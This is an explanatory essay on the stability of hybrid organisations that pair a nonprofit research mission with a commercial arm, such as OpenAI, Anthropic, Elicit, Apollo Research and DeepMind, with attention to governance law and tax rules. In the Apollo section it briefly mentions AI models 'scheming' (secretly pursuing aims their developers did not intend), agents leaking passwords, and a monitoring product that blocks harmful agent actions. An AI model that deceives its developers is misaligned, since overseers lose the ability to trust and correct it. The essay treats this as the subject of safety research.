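# How stable are organisations that combine a nonprofit research mission with a commercial arm?

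## What these organisations are and what stability means for them

A hybrid organisation pursues a charitable mission and also sells goods or services for profit. It may be a single legal body or a linked group. Its commercial arm, the part that earns the revenue, may be a department, a subsidiary or a company that the charity controls. The best-known research hybrid is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It began as a charity in 2015 and now consists of a charity and the very large company it controls.

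Older hybrids are easy to find, especially in northern Europe. In *Enterprise Foundations*, Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) list Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Robert Bosch and Rolex among the companies owned by foundations, along with three of Denmark's four largest companies. In most of these cases, a founder with a working business gave the shares to a foundation, whereas OpenAI began as a charity and later sought investment. The Danish record is therefore less reassuring for organisations like OpenAI, because a charity that needs investors has to offer them something in return, which a foundation that was given a working business mostly does not have to do.

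### Charities, companies and the PBC

A nonprofit may make a surplus and save it or spend it on salaries or equipment, but it may not pay it out to the people who control the organisation. Lawyers call this rule the non-distribution constraint. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can sell it and keep the proceeds.

A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognises as benefiting the public, and the law ties its property to that purpose. In California, as the law firm Stimmel Law explains, a charity's assets count as trust property, and its directors must run it in keeping with the purposes it was formed for. Lorman (2018) describes three duties of directors. The duty of care requires them to give the attention that an ordinarily prudent person would, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in what they reasonably believe to be the organisation's best interests. Company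 directors owe much the same two duties. The duty of obedience requires a charity's directors to stay within its purposes and see that it pursues its mission, so they cannot simply switch to a more lucrative purpose.

Nonprofits have no shareholders to complain, so the state attorney general, who supervises charities in the US, is mainly responsible for enforcing these duties. In his foreword to the California Department of Justice's *Guide for Charities*, Xavier Becerra, then the state's attorney general, committed to protecting charitable assets and making sure nobody diverts donations.

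A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company, though its name sounds like a charity's. It can pay dividends to its shareholders, and they can sell their shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

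The directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider workers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders, according to the law firm Cooley's memo *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The difference between an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation (PBC) is greatest when control of the company is for sale. An ordinary board must then seek the best price reasonably available, a rule called Revlon after the case that established it. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, that Revlon does not bind the directors of a PBC.

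So a PBC's board may put the mission ahead of the price. Very little forces it to:

- A director's balancing decision stands if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.
- Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is supposed to help.
- The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders.
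- Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less.

A 2% stake in OpenAI's PBC was worth about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation. Delaware also made PBC status easier to give up in 2020, when it stopped requiring a supermajority shareholder vote to convert to or from it.

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes its public benefit corporation (PBC) as "required to advance its stated mission". That is a generous reading of the statute, because a PBC's directors have to weigh the mission against other interests, whereas a charity's directors have to pursue it.

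### Why a research charity starts a business

The most obvious reason for a research nonprofit to add a commercial arm is that donors do not give enough. OpenAI (2024) reports that in its early years it received $137 million in cash donations, and cloud-computing credits and discounts worth at least another $100 million. In 2019 it estimated that it would need around $10 billion, about 40 times what donors had given, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

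Donations can also depend on very few people. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the cash donated, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, it wrote of spending billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Hiring is particularly difficult for a charity because it can pay a good salary but has no shares to offer, and a researcher's other offers may include shares that could be worth far more than the salary. The new arm could offer something close to a start-up's equity.

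OpenAI published its donation figures while arguing for a structure that investors would prefer, so it had a motive to make donations look inadequate. The gap is wide enough that it would remain even if OpenAI had exaggerated somewhat. The figures show that OpenAI needed outside capital for the research it had chosen to do, but not which terms it had to accept, and those terms kept changing. In March 2019 OpenAI said that it could build the most value by concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products". By 2020 it needed to show that the technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built a product. By the end of 2024 it reported that investors needed conventional equity at the scale it now had in mind.

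### The case for trusting a nonprofit

A commercial arm fits poorly with the usual reason for trusting a charity. The standard account of that reason is the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's contract-failure theory, which concerns people who cannot check what they are paying for. Someone who donates to famine relief abroad never sees the food arrive, and a nursing-home patient's family sees only a little of the care. A for-profit supplier could cut quality and its owners could keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers could cut quality too, but they have less reason to, because the non-distribution constraint stops them from taking the savings as profit. Donors and buyers who understand this will prefer the nonprofit. Research seems to fit the theory well, since a funder often cannot tell a careful negative result from a careless one.

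Hwang and Lund (2025) think that the contract-failure theory explains less than it used to. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), a short version of their argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives counterexamples. Applicants can now learn a good deal about colleges from university rankings, yet nonprofit colleges persist. Patients can hardly judge a dentist's work, yet most dental practices are for-profit. Hwang and Lund argue that an organisation's purpose instead explains much of why it is nonprofit or for-profit. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It also rejects the theory's basic comparison between what a nonprofit manager and a for-profit manager would each gain personally from cheating.

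These are good objections to treating the word "nonprofit" as a mark of quality, but the constraint probably still removes one temptation, which is to take the profits home. A hybrid brings that temptation back for everyone who holds a stake in the commercial arm. In 2019 OpenAI's for-profit arm already employed most of its staff. OpenAI tried to address the problem on the nonprofit's board by allowing only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time, and by letting only directors without one vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Under that arrangement, Hansmann's reason for trust applied to a few board members and hardly anyone else at OpenAI.

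### OpenAI and Anthropic in brief

- 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit research lab.
- March 2019: It creates a "capped-profit" arm under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors can earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit gets the rest.
- November 2023: The nonprofit's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalisation. Investors now hold ordinary shares in a PBC, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control and a stake that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, values at about $130 billion.
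- 18 May 2026: After a three-week trial, a federal judge dismisses Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity. An advisory jury had found that he sued too late.
- September 2026: Altman rules out a stock-market listing that year and cites AI safety, as reported by Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors.

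### Three tests of stability

People who disagree about whether a hybrid is stable are often asking different questions. Three are worth keeping apart.

An organisation passes the survival test if it still exists and still does its work. Accounts and company registers usually show whether it does. Foundation-owned companies have an advantage on this test because, as Thomsen and Kavadis put it, their owners are perpetual and the companies are not for sale.

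The control test is whether the nonprofit still holds legal powers that bind the company, and whether it could use them. The size of its shareholding is a poor guide. At the recapitalisation the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft's share of about 27%, yet it appoints every director and can replace any of them. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special Class N share would preserve the Foundation's control of the board even if it sold its whole stake. It is harder to say whether the Foundation could use this power, because most of the directors who might have to overrule the company's board also sat on it. When the new structure began, all but one of them did, and a second was due to leave the company's board within a year.

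A hybrid passes the mission test if it still follows its mission in hard cases, where the mission and revenue favour different choices. One such case is deciding whether to hold back a profitable product that may be dangerous. A hybrid can grow for years without facing a hard case, and observers can't tell whether it would pass from choices that serve both mission and revenue, or from an unchanged mission statement.

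Some of the numbers that look relevant are not much better. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported that the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and had awarded about $41 million in grants that year. The grants equalled only about 0.025 per cent of the holding, but this is weak evidence against the Foundation because it entered the year with only about $14 million on hand and the recapitalisation came at the end of October. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain takes a better approach in its *November update*. It reckons that OpenAI's use of the new structure may matter more than the structure's legal terms, and it proposes five indicators to track over the following year.

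Musk's lawsuit could have led a court to rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding mission, but the jury never reached that question because it found that he had sued too late, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

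The two sides also disagreed about what a commercial arm is. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. A gift shop contributes to a museum's mission only by funding it. OpenAI, however, had written in 2024 that its products were themselves a way of delivering AI's benefits to people. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) makes roughly this distinction between "differentiated" hybrids, which keep charitable and commercial work apart, and "integrated" hybrids, which do both through the same activity. The mission test is much harder to apply to an integrated hybrid because its managers can describe almost any sale as part of the mission.

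An organisation can pass the survival test and fail the other two. MPower Financing, the company in the *Drakes Landing* case, is close to a real example. It is a Delaware PBC that finances international students' studies, and it was running out of cash at the start of 2025. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its shares, agreed to lend it $28.125 million more. According to Cooley, they got in return the right to name a majority of the board and to veto mergers, new borrowing and the hiring of managers. They could also convert their existing loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, which would raise their stake to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the case.

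MPower had no nonprofit parent, but suppose a charity had founded it and controlled the board until the rescue. The company would survive, because it would have its money and still be making loans, but the charity would have lost control without anyone selling the company. If the new directors then stopped lending to students from the poorest countries because those loans earned least, they would have put profit ahead of the mission in the first hard case. The charter would still state the public benefit, and Delaware law would probably protect the decision if the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

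## Choosing the legal form for the commercial work

When MPower ran short of cash, its lenders could largely dictate the terms. A charity has much more bargaining power before it starts its business. The legal form it chooses will determine who controls the business and who receives the profit, and these can be different people. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, uses "aligned structuring" to mean designs that divide control and cash flows among founders, investors and other stakeholders so that the public interest comes before profit.

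The table below starts with the form closest to the charity and ends with the most distant.

| Form | Who owns the business | Who appoints its directors | Who gets the profit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales inside the charity | The charity, as part of itself | The charity's board, which often picks its own successors | The charity | It has no shares to sell, so the business stays small or absorbs the charity's staff |
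| Wholly owned subsidiary | The charity | The charity | The charity, after company tax | The business runs short of capital, or the charity props it up with donations |
| Controlled company with outside investors | The charity, investors and often staff | The charity, sometimes with the investors' agreement | All the shareholders | The charity keeps its legal control but comes to depend on people who dislike its use |
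| Company with a purpose trust | Founders, staff and investors | The trust for some or most seats, shareholders for the rest | The shareholders | The trustees have votes but no money, and rely on the company for information |
| Spin-out without control | Founders, staff and investors, sometimes with a stake for the charity | The shareholders | The shareholders | The company drops the mission, or the charity has no staff left to pursue it |

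### Selling from inside the charity

Many charities sell things without setting up a company, such as universities that charge tuition and museums that charge for entry. Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, started this way. In *AMA Ought*, a question-and-answer session held before Elicit became a company, Ought described an experiment with collecting donations from researchers who used the tool. It said it might later offer something more commercial, such as an interface for research organisations to run Elicit on their own documents.

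US tax law limits how much commercial work a charity can do itself. A charity pays no tax on income from work that advances its charitable purposes, but it pays the ordinary corporate tax rate on "unrelated business income", which comes from a business that it carries on regularly and that isn't substantially related to those purposes. An AI safety charity that charges developers to test their models could probably show that the work is related. If it also built ordinary websites for paying clients, it would owe tax on the profit, even if it spent all of it on safety research. A charity can lose its exemption altogether if unrelated business becomes a large enough part of its work.

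### Putting the business in a subsidiary

A charity can move its business into a company that it owns outright, as the Mozilla Foundation did with the Firefox browser. The company pays its own tax, and the charity can normally receive dividends tax-free. The separation also usually protects the charity's other property if someone sues the company.

A charity can get the tax advantage without owning the whole company. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this before the recapitalisation. Income from a partnership passes through to the partners for tax purposes, so a charity that is a partner may owe tax on its share. OpenAI's main operating company had therefore elected to pay tax as a corporation, which made it a "blocker" that kept unrelated income from reaching the nonprofit. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From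 Income Tax* for 2024, the parent reported one employee and no unrelated business revenue.

If a research charity owns more than half of a subsidiary, the interest, rent and royalties it collects from that company are generally taxable, even though dividends are treated more favourably. A charity that licenses its inventions to its own subsidiary for a royalty may therefore owe the tax it set up the subsidiary to avoid.

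Raising capital is a bigger difficulty. A wholly owned company can borrow, reinvest its earnings or ask its parent for money, but it can't sell shares and remain wholly owned. Those sources may be enough for a business that sells training courses, but they are very unlikely to pay for large AI models.

### Letting investors in while keeping control

A charity can control a company without owning most of it. Before the recapitalisation, OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned a small company that served as general partner of the investors' partnership and as manager of the operating company beneath it. The nonprofit's authority came from the management agreements. Aprill and colleagues infer from the nonprofit's tax return that its financial interest in the operating company was 50% or less.

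Keeping control can also help with tax. Aprill and colleagues recount a 2004 ruling by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about a university that started a teacher-training company with a commercial partner. Each side owned half and chose three of the six directors, but only the university could approve the curriculum, materials, instructors and standard for passing. The IRS concluded that the venture neither endangered the university's tax exemption nor produced unrelated income. The ruling did not apply to OpenAI's structure, but OpenAI followed its guidance anyway. The arrangement is also a useful model for smaller hybrids, because the university kept control of the teaching without holding a majority.

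Legal control can still be hard to use. Aprill and colleagues admired how carefully OpenAI's documents were drafted, but warned that they would have no effect unless the directors carried out their duties. When the board dismissed Altman, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and many of them stood to gain from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion.

The foundation-owned companies of northern Europe are the older version of this form. According to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), the foundation at a minimum appoints the company's directors, in co-operation with any minority investors, and approves mergers and share issues. It usually also wants a say in strategy and the choice of chief executive. The founder cannot take back the gift to the foundation. In Denmark, a government agency must approve changes to the foundation's charter and can replace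 its board, though it rarely does.

Thomsen also lists weaknesses of foundation ownership. Without owners who want profit, managers may pay too little attention to costs. No outsider can buy the company to remove bad managers, and a foundation that fears losing its majority may refuse new investment. These problems seem to matter less in big firms. A study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 found that the large ones earned better returns on their assets than other large firms, while the small ones did worse than other small firms. This is a correlation, and it may be that successful companies grew large. Even so, a charity starting a business is better compared with the small firms than with Novo Nordisk.

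### The American limit on foundation ownership

Foundation-owned companies are rare in the United States, and tax law is probably one of the main reasons. US law divides charities into private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, and public charities, which mostly have broader support. Congress limited private foundations' business holdings in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Under *Internal Revenue Code § 4943*, a private foundation may generally hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever is held by "disqualified persons" such as its managers, its large donors and their families. If those insiders together hold 20% or less of the voting stock, the foundation may also hold non-voting stock. These rules let a private foundation profit from a company but usually prevent it from having the control a charity needs to keep a business to its mission.

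According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, a foundation with holdings above the limit first owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, then 200% if it has not sold the excess by the end of the period allowed. Enforcement began slowly because Congress had given foundations with existing holdings ten years or longer to sell. In the early 1980s, the IRS still described the limit as one of the least applied provisions of its kind.

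In 2018 Congress added an exception that tax lawyers call "Newman's Own", after the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. Bloomberg Tax's *Newman's Own Exception to Excess Business Holdings Rule* sets out the conditions:

- The foundation must hold all of the voting stock throughout the year.
- It must have acquired its whole interest by some means other than purchase, such as a gift.
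- The company must distribute its profits to the foundation within 120 days of the end of the tax year.
- The company must operate independently of the foundation.

This arrangement suits an established business, such as a salad-dressing company, whose owner wants to give it away. It is of little use to a research company, which will probably want to reinvest its profits and sell voting shares.

OpenAI's parent is exempt from the limit because it is a public charity, although it renamed itself a foundation. It reported on its 2024 return that it was not a private foundation, and Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalisation. If the limit applied, the Foundation's 26% stake alone would exceed it by at least six percentage points. At the October 2025 valuation that excess was worth about $30 billion, so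 the first tax would be about $3 billion and the second about $60 billion. The Class N share, through which the Foundation appoints the board, could increase the excess. The Foundation is also exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion.

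Anyone copying this structure should check regularly that the parent still qualifies as a public charity. A charity usually qualifies by showing enough public support over five years, and dividends count as investment income in that calculation, so a successful company could make it harder for its parent to qualify. OpenAI's parent received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, down from about $5 million the year before. The IRS also applies the holdings limit to certain "supporting organisations", charities set up to support other charities.

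### Giving oversight to a purpose trust

A purpose trust serves an aim and has no beneficiaries who own its property. It can oversee a company that has no parent charity. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does this through its Class T shares, which give it no meaningful share of the profits.

This form is simpler than a charity with a subsidiary for founders starting from nothing, because they have no charitable property to value or protect. The trustees are in a weaker position than a Danish foundation, though, because a foundation that receives dividends can hire its own advisers and has a financial reason to follow the company closely. Trustees without a stake need another source of money for advisers and another reason to follow the company.

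Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that the choice of form makes much difference. She compares Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. All three are also spending heavily on AI. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Her comparison is good evidence that legal form does not remove the pressure to raise capital, but weaker evidence about a trust that oversees a company with modest capital needs.

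*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, from the Harvard Law Review, is also pessimistic about OpenAI and Anthropic, but it suggests that the biggest threat to such companies' missions may come from the surrounding technology industry rather than from traditional shareholders. If so, a trust that can outvote investors is only a partial defence, because it can't stop engineers from leaving for better offers.

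### Spinning the work out: Ought and Apollo Research

Ought ran Elicit inside the charity until 2023, when it announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there (Ought, 2023). Ought's directors, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision. According to Ought, they had no conflicts of interest involving the new company, and they relied on nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Such precautions are important in any spin-out because the people leaving to run the company have an interest in buying the charity's property cheaply.

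The new company, Elicit, was free to grow and raised $9 million in a round led by the investment fund Fifty Years. It reported that more than 200,000 researchers were using its tool each month. Ought kept shares in Elicit but expected to do very little for the next few years. It might start work again if Elicit made money for its investors.

That was a reasonable deal for a charity whose main project was Elicit. The researchers got a better-funded tool, and the charity will share in any financial success. But Ought's announcement mentions only an equity stake, not a right to appoint directors or block a change of mission. If Elicit turned to more lucrative work, Ought's stake would be worth more, but Ought would have little power to object.

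Apollo Research, which tests AI models for "scheming" (secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), took longer to make a similar move. It had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a PBC because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply and wanted to sell safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). The PBC bought the intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Fifty Years led this investment round too. Apollo had discussed the possible change publicly since 2023 and had told its donors about it in advance.

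Unlike Ought, Apollo announced a safeguard inside the new company. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo. With one seat in three, or two in six, mission directors can ask awkward questions and put objections on the record, but they cannot outvote the other directors. The safeguard will be much weaker if the majority can also replace them.

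By May, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company was offering Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents and blocks harmful actions, and was still studying scheming and working on government policy. This is encouraging, but four months is too short to show much. Apollo also expected philanthropy to keep paying for part of its governance work and research, so its donors now have to consider whether their gifts make the shareholders richer.

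PBC status seems to have done these start-ups little harm. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued in *The case for AGI safety products* that safety work could be profitable. A commenter from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no investor had seemed to care that Fulcrum was a PBC, and thought the same was true of a second company. Two companies are weak evidence, but the statute requires so little that early investors would have good reason to be indifferent.

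### When the customer is not the beneficiary

How much protection a charity needs depends partly on who its customers are. Ebrahim and colleagues call an organisation an integrated hybrid if its customers are also the people it exists to help, and a differentiated hybrid if it sells to one group and uses the profit to help another. In an account of their work, TriplePundit gives microfinance as an example of an integrated hybrid, since its borrowers are the poor people it aims to help.

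Differentiated hybrids need stronger safeguards because their customers have no reason to notice when the charitable work shrinks. If a museum's gift shop keeps its profits to open more shops, the people buying postcards are just as happy as before. An integrated lender's beneficiaries are also its customers, so it may lose business if it treats poor borrowers badly. It can still drift from its mission by moving to richer borrowers, which outsiders may struggle to distinguish from ordinary growth. A differentiated hybrid needs some protection that does not depend on its customers, such as a fixed share of profits for the charity or a research budget that the company's managers cannot cut.

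Elicit is fairly clearly integrated, since the researchers who use it are the people it was built for. Apollo is harder to place. Each sale of a product that stops AI agents from misbehaving arguably does good, but the buyers are companies that want to protect their own systems, while Apollo's mission is to reduce extreme risks to everyone. A buyer may pay to stop an agent from leaking passwords but have no interest in whether models five years from now will deceive their developers. For its work on that longer-term risk, Apollo needs the safeguards of a differentiated hybrid, even if the same staff also work on the product.

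### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, shows what can happen when an organisation asks for independence after it has been sold. According to 9to5Google, which drew on a report in *1843* magazine, the two companies had already signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board, whose membership was secret, control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

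After the sale to Google, DeepMind's founders reportedly proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. After years of talks, Google refused, pointing to how much it had already spent on DeepMind.

Google's refusal to grant DeepMind independence is easy to understand. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could have turned Google down and looked for another buyer. Afterwards, Google owned the company and was paying for its research, so it would have received nothing in return for granting independence. The founders could still threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the company.

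In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that the mission had not changed and that his main focus was the plan for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers worried that the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy. It is hard to know how much has changed, because the engineers were anonymous and Google has a reputation to protect. A separate legal structure would have given DeepMind rights it could rely on even if Google changed its mind.

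Settling the terms early is still not enough if an organisation will need more money later. OpenAI's early investors agreed in writing that the mission came before profit. Aprill and colleagues note that the operating company advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The later investors wanted ordinary shares and were not bound by the terms the early ones had accepted.

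## Giving the nonprofit rights that bind the company

A charity's rights bind both early and later investors if they are in the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Rights set out in a contract bind only the parties that sign it, and a board can usually repeal its own resolution at its next meeting.

OpenAI's current control terms use all three. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of these terms. OpenAI agreed to it on 27 October 2025, and in return the state did not object to the recapitalisation, which took place the next day. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained nearly the same commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice lists in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

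| The Foundation's right | Source of the right | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the company's directors | Class N shares, under the certificate of incorporation | The company, with the Foundation's written approval |
| Vetoes over a new mission or a sale | Class N shares, under the certificate of incorporation | The company, with the Foundation's written approval |
| A duty on the company's directors to consider only the mission in safety questions | Certificate of incorporation | The company, with the Foundation's written approval |
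| Approval of the company's safety and security decisions | Contract between the Foundation and the company | The two parties together |
| The powers of the Foundation's safety committee | Resolution of the Foundation's board, September 2024 | The Foundation's board |
| Free use of the company's staff and research | Contract between the Foundation and the company | The company cannot end it without the Foundation's consent |

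The company can't remove any of these rights on its own, but the Foundation's board can agree to weaken all of them, and it may also give up its Class N shares. It would have to notify the attorney general before making the most important changes. Even so, the terms protect the Foundation from the company much better than they protect it from its own directors.

### Appointing and removing directors

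The Foundation can replace the directors of OpenAI Group, but it cannot run the company itself. If it disliked a plan to put more advertising in ChatGPT, it could not cancel the plan and would have to persuade the directors or replace them. This would be slow, though the directors would have a reason to listen because they could lose their seats.

Investors can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This was not much of a threat at the recapitalisation. The Foundation held 26%, so if each share carries one vote, the other shareholders needed about 90% of the remaining votes. Without Microsoft, they had only 47% of the total, short of two thirds. The Foundation would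 also have chosen any replacement.

The Foundation's ordinary shares therefore help it keep control. It could sell them and still appoint the board, as Bracy argues, but it would lose the votes that protect the people it appoints. A broad group of investors could then dismiss three directors from a board of nine, wait a year, and dismiss three more. A charity that has to accept a clause like this should try to keep more than a third of the votes, which is enough to block a dismissal.

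### Vetoes and the mission-only duty

As long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that does disproportionate harm to the Class N holder's rights.

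These vetoes would have stopped much of what happened at MPower, where lenders gained a majority of the board in return for a rescue loan. But they don't cover borrowing. For example, a loan agreement could let the lender demand immediate repayment if OpenAI withdrew its best-selling model. The Foundation would keep all its current legal rights, but using one of them could bankrupt the company.

The duty to consider only the mission is more unusual. On most questions, the directors of OpenAI Group balance the mission against other interests, as the directors of any PBC do, but on safety and security issues the certificate forbids them to consider the shareholders' financial interests. A director could not properly vote to shorten the safety tests on a new model because delaying its release would cost revenue.

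Bracy points out that the company's articles don't define "safety or security issue". Under the California memorandum, the term includes everything decided by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board that can halt a model's release. Testing whether a model helps people build weapons must count. Lobbying against a safety law may not, and Not For Private Gain criticises the duty for not explicitly covering it. Dividing computing power between products and safety research is harder to classify. The memorandum assigns nobody to settle such cases, so the company's board will probably decide first, and it could treat the question as an ordinary budget item. A drafter can avoid this problem by letting the overseers decide what falls within their remit.

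### Information, staff and money for the overseers

The SSC's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Zico Kolter, who held the post at the recapitalisation, gained the right to observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety. This access is useful but depends on what managers tell the directors, so Kolter might never see a worrying test result that doesn't reach the company's board.

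The Foundation can also ask OpenAI Group for the staff, research, models and other support that it reasonably needs for its mission, and the company must provide them without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Smaller hybrids should consider copying this term because it places little burden on a young company and prevents the company from cutting off support during a dispute.

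Borrowed staff are still a poor substitute for the charity's own. An engineer who helps the SSC for a month will then return to a job at the company, and may own its shares, so it would take courage to recommend halting a major product. Not For Private Gain argues that it is unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and that the SSC should have full-time staff and outside experts. The Foundation can now afford to hire whomever it needs. Most charities cannot, so they should put a fixed annual budget for oversight into the agreement while investors still want them to sign.

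The memorandum also requires anyone who sits on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. Outside lawyers provide it together with the company's own chief compliance officer, who is an odd choice because the training covers when to overrule the company.

### When the same people sit on both boards

Training would matter less if the two boards shared fewer directors. Not For Private Gain warns that if the many directors who sit on both boards turn out to be loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors would mean almost nothing. It would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk.

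The attorneys general required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. California specified a "current" director, which suggests that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's, while a newcomer would satisfy Delaware's version. Two directors can object and ask for evidence, but they can't outvote the rest unless the board is very small.

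A stricter rule would let only nonprofit directors who do not sit on the company's board vote on removing a company director or waiving a veto. Without such a rule, directors who sit on both boards vote on whether to dismiss themselves. OpenAI had a similar rule in 2019 for directors with financial stakes.

The best evidence on overlapping boards comes from Denmark. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) studied 110 companies, each with a foundation that held more than half the votes, between 2003 and 2008. They gave each foundation a point for each of six features:

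- no more than two of its directors sat on the company's board;
- the company also had private outside shareholders;
- the company's shares traded on the stock exchange;
- the foundation owned more than one company;
- its office had a different address from the company's;
- its charter stated a general charitable purpose.

The second and third features could not occur together, so the highest possible score was five. Hansmann and Thomsen expected directors with high scores to look at the company from a distance, as an owner would. They compared the scores with return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns.

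Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for the others. Returns were highest when company directors held some of the foundation's board seats but no more than a quarter, which meant one or two on a typical board of six. Companies that shared no directors with their foundation did worse than average, perhaps because nobody on the foundation's board knew the business well. After controlling for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point on the index was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher.

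Profit may have led to separation instead, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares and pay for a second office. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen worked out what 84 of the foundations would have scored in 1998. The 1998 scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, but 1998 profits predicted neither later profits nor higher scores. This is decent evidence that the structure made some difference. The relationship was no longer significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, but this was a weak test because few foundations had changed their structure during those years. They also could not separate the effect of the boards from that of the other five features.

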